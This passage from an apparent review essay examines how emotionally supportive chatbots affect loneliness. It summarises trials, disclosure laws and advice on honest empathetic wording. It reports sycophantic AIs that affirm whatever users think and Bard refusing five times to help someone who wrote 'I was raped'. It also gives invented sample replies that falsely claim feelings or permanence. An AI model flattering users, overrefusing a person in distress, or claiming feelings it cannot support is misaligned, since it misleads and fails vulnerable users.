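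Perry's argument is therefore strong against the belief that a machine will act on the user's behalf, but it doesn't show that the comfort is worthless. Inzlicht and colleagues are concerned with how someone feels after a reply, and don't claim that the comfort predicts anything. Perry is concerned with what that person can count on later. Which of these matters more to the user probably depends on how often they return to the machine.

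### Trials that last for weeks

OpenAI and MIT ran the first large trial of this question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. In the revised results of October 2025, these conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use it more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

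Other trials compared chatbot use with other activities. In April 2026, UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* described one with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported a drop of about nine percent.

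The chatbot Sam improved students' moods compared with journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects the students missed the chance to give something back. They were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. If Li is right, making Sam more empathetic wouldn't have helped, though the trial didn't test that explanation directly.

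*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Giving people a chatbot has thus not clearly changed how lonely they are, but taking it away has made them slightly less lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and software blocked more than thirty assistants. A control group gave them up for one day and the other participants for two weeks.

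Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. A trial with 183 people could easily miss a difference that small. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their general mood and well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 participants answered that survey.

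False beliefs about machine feelings probably don't explain this result. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. An assistant can apparently displace human contact without being presented as a friend. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

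### When human company seems worse

Inzlicht and colleagues predicted in 2024 that people used to tireless machine empathy might become harsher judges of human empathy, which is more conditional and restrained. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever users thought, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives.

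Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for much of the difference in satisfaction, which fits the prediction, although such an analysis can't prove causation.

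The difference in satisfaction is about a fifth of a point, and three weeks is short. The difference also comes from agreement, and a chatbot could be kind without agreeing so readily, though users may not want one that does this. When 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

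Some people have felt almost as understood by an AI as by their friends and relatives. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, however, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Both may be true, because someone can feel that a chatbot understood their problem without feeling that anybody knows them.

### Dependence and attachment

Evidence about longer use is scarcer and weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using chatbots heavily for company reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in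 the same follow-up survey, so a shrinking social life could have led to the chatbot use rather than resulted from it.

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas argues that attachment theory, which explains how people seek and give care, also explains relationships with AI companions. Neuroscience News describes a study that applied an attachment questionnaire to AI use, but cautions that the results don't mean people are forming genuine attachments to AI. A questionnaire designed for human relationships can produce sensible scores for chatbot use without showing that the two kinds of relationship are the same.

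A minority of users clearly do come to harm. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. In the headline, chatbots are apparently "causing" these harms, which is a stronger claim than the link the paper describes. The paper also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness. Averages from trials are weak evidence about these cases, because a trial of a few hundred volunteers could miss a severe harm that affects one user in ten thousand.

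### Disclosure and the law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it isn't one. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours, and suggest that they take a break. New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Under a more general rule in the EU's AI Act, starting August 2, 2026, providers must let people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

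These notices all correct the belief that a person is writing, which companion users are the least likely to hold. A user who knows his companion is software but thinks it loves him will learn nothing from "You are talking to an AI." The three-hour interval is also a poor fit for emotional use, because someone who talks to an agent for twenty minutes every night would never reach it. In New York, they would still see the opening notice.

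The evidence suggests that notices do little to change deeper beliefs. Bhat and Long cite research from 2012, long before chatbots like these, in which people's own theories of how a system works were hard to change, and disclosures or fine print rarely corrected them. Labels lower people's ratings of an AI's empathy, so a notice can have some effect. But participants in the three-week experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and those with the sycophantic one still felt almost as well understood by it as by people. To test reminders directly, researchers could randomly assign users of AI companions to receive them or not, then ask about each of the four beliefs after a month.

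A disclosure can also hurt someone if it replaces help. Cuadra and colleagues typed "I was raped" into Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, five times. Bard declined to help each time, typically giving the accurate reason that it was only a language model. A timed reminder is milder, but it could feel like a rebuff if it appears just after someone has described their father's last hours.

### Concern without claimed feelings

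Designers can avoid some of this by changing the replies so that they need less correcting. The replies in the left column are invented examples, and each makes a claim the agent probably can't support.

| Reply | What it claims | A more honest version |
|---|---|---|
| "My heart is breaking with you." | The agent feels grief | "That's a terrible loss." |
| "I'll always be here for you." | It will never change or shut down | "You can come back to this whenever you want to." |
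| "I know exactly how you feel." | It understands completely | "It sounds as though you keep going back to that flight. Is that right?" |
| "I've been thinking about you since March." | It has thoughts between conversations | "In March you told me about your dad. How have things been since?" |

Replies that avoid claiming to share a feeling or care probably seem only slightly less empathetic, since labeling replies as AI-written mainly lowers the ratings of those that make such claims. An agent that discloses it is an AI therefore gains least from these claims, which are also the hardest to defend.

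Banning every emotional word would go too far. "I'm so sorry about your dad" is partly a convention, like a recorded apology for a late train, which nobody takes as a sign of sadness. It becomes misleading when the agent elaborates on it, or repeats it when the user sincerely asks whether the agent feels anything. The agent should answer that question directly. Cuadra and colleagues quote Replika as answering that it could simulate emotional responses but was "not truly capable of experiencing emotions as a human would." That is much better than claiming to be heartbroken, though an agent could add that nobody fully understands what goes on inside such systems.

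More careful wording doesn't correct users' belief that the machine understands more than it does. An agent that usually guesses well will seem to know the user even if it always asks "Is that right?", and its memory of a conversation in March will strengthen that impression.

### Referring users to other people

A machine that can't act on someone's behalf can at least point them to people who can. The student trial supports this in a general way, since daily texts with a stranger helped in a way the supportive chatbot didn't. ElliQ, a social robot for older adults, prompts its users to contact relatives and stay involved with their communities. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that he likes this approach because it "supports rather than supplants" human relationships, though his endorsement doesn't show that it works.

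A suggestion to ring a friend may work better early in a conversation, before the agent has offered much comfort of its own. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then asked how they expected a conversation with a friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. A suggestion made at the end of a long and flattering conversation would therefore reach people when they feel least need to follow it.

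Some users need a referral to a professional more than they need a friend. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had relied on medication to cope with anxiety and exams. His AI companion helped him manage stress and suggested activities for his physical well-being, and he later stopped both the medication and therapy. He regarded this as a success, and it may have been one. But a companion should urge a user who plans to stop medication to talk to the prescriber first, because it can't examine them or notice if they get worse.

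"Talk to your family" would be bad advice for the person whose brother has stopped answering. The agent could ask whether anyone else knew the father, such as an aunt or an old colleague, or name a bereavement group. Some people have nobody like that. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion could be worth more to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult.
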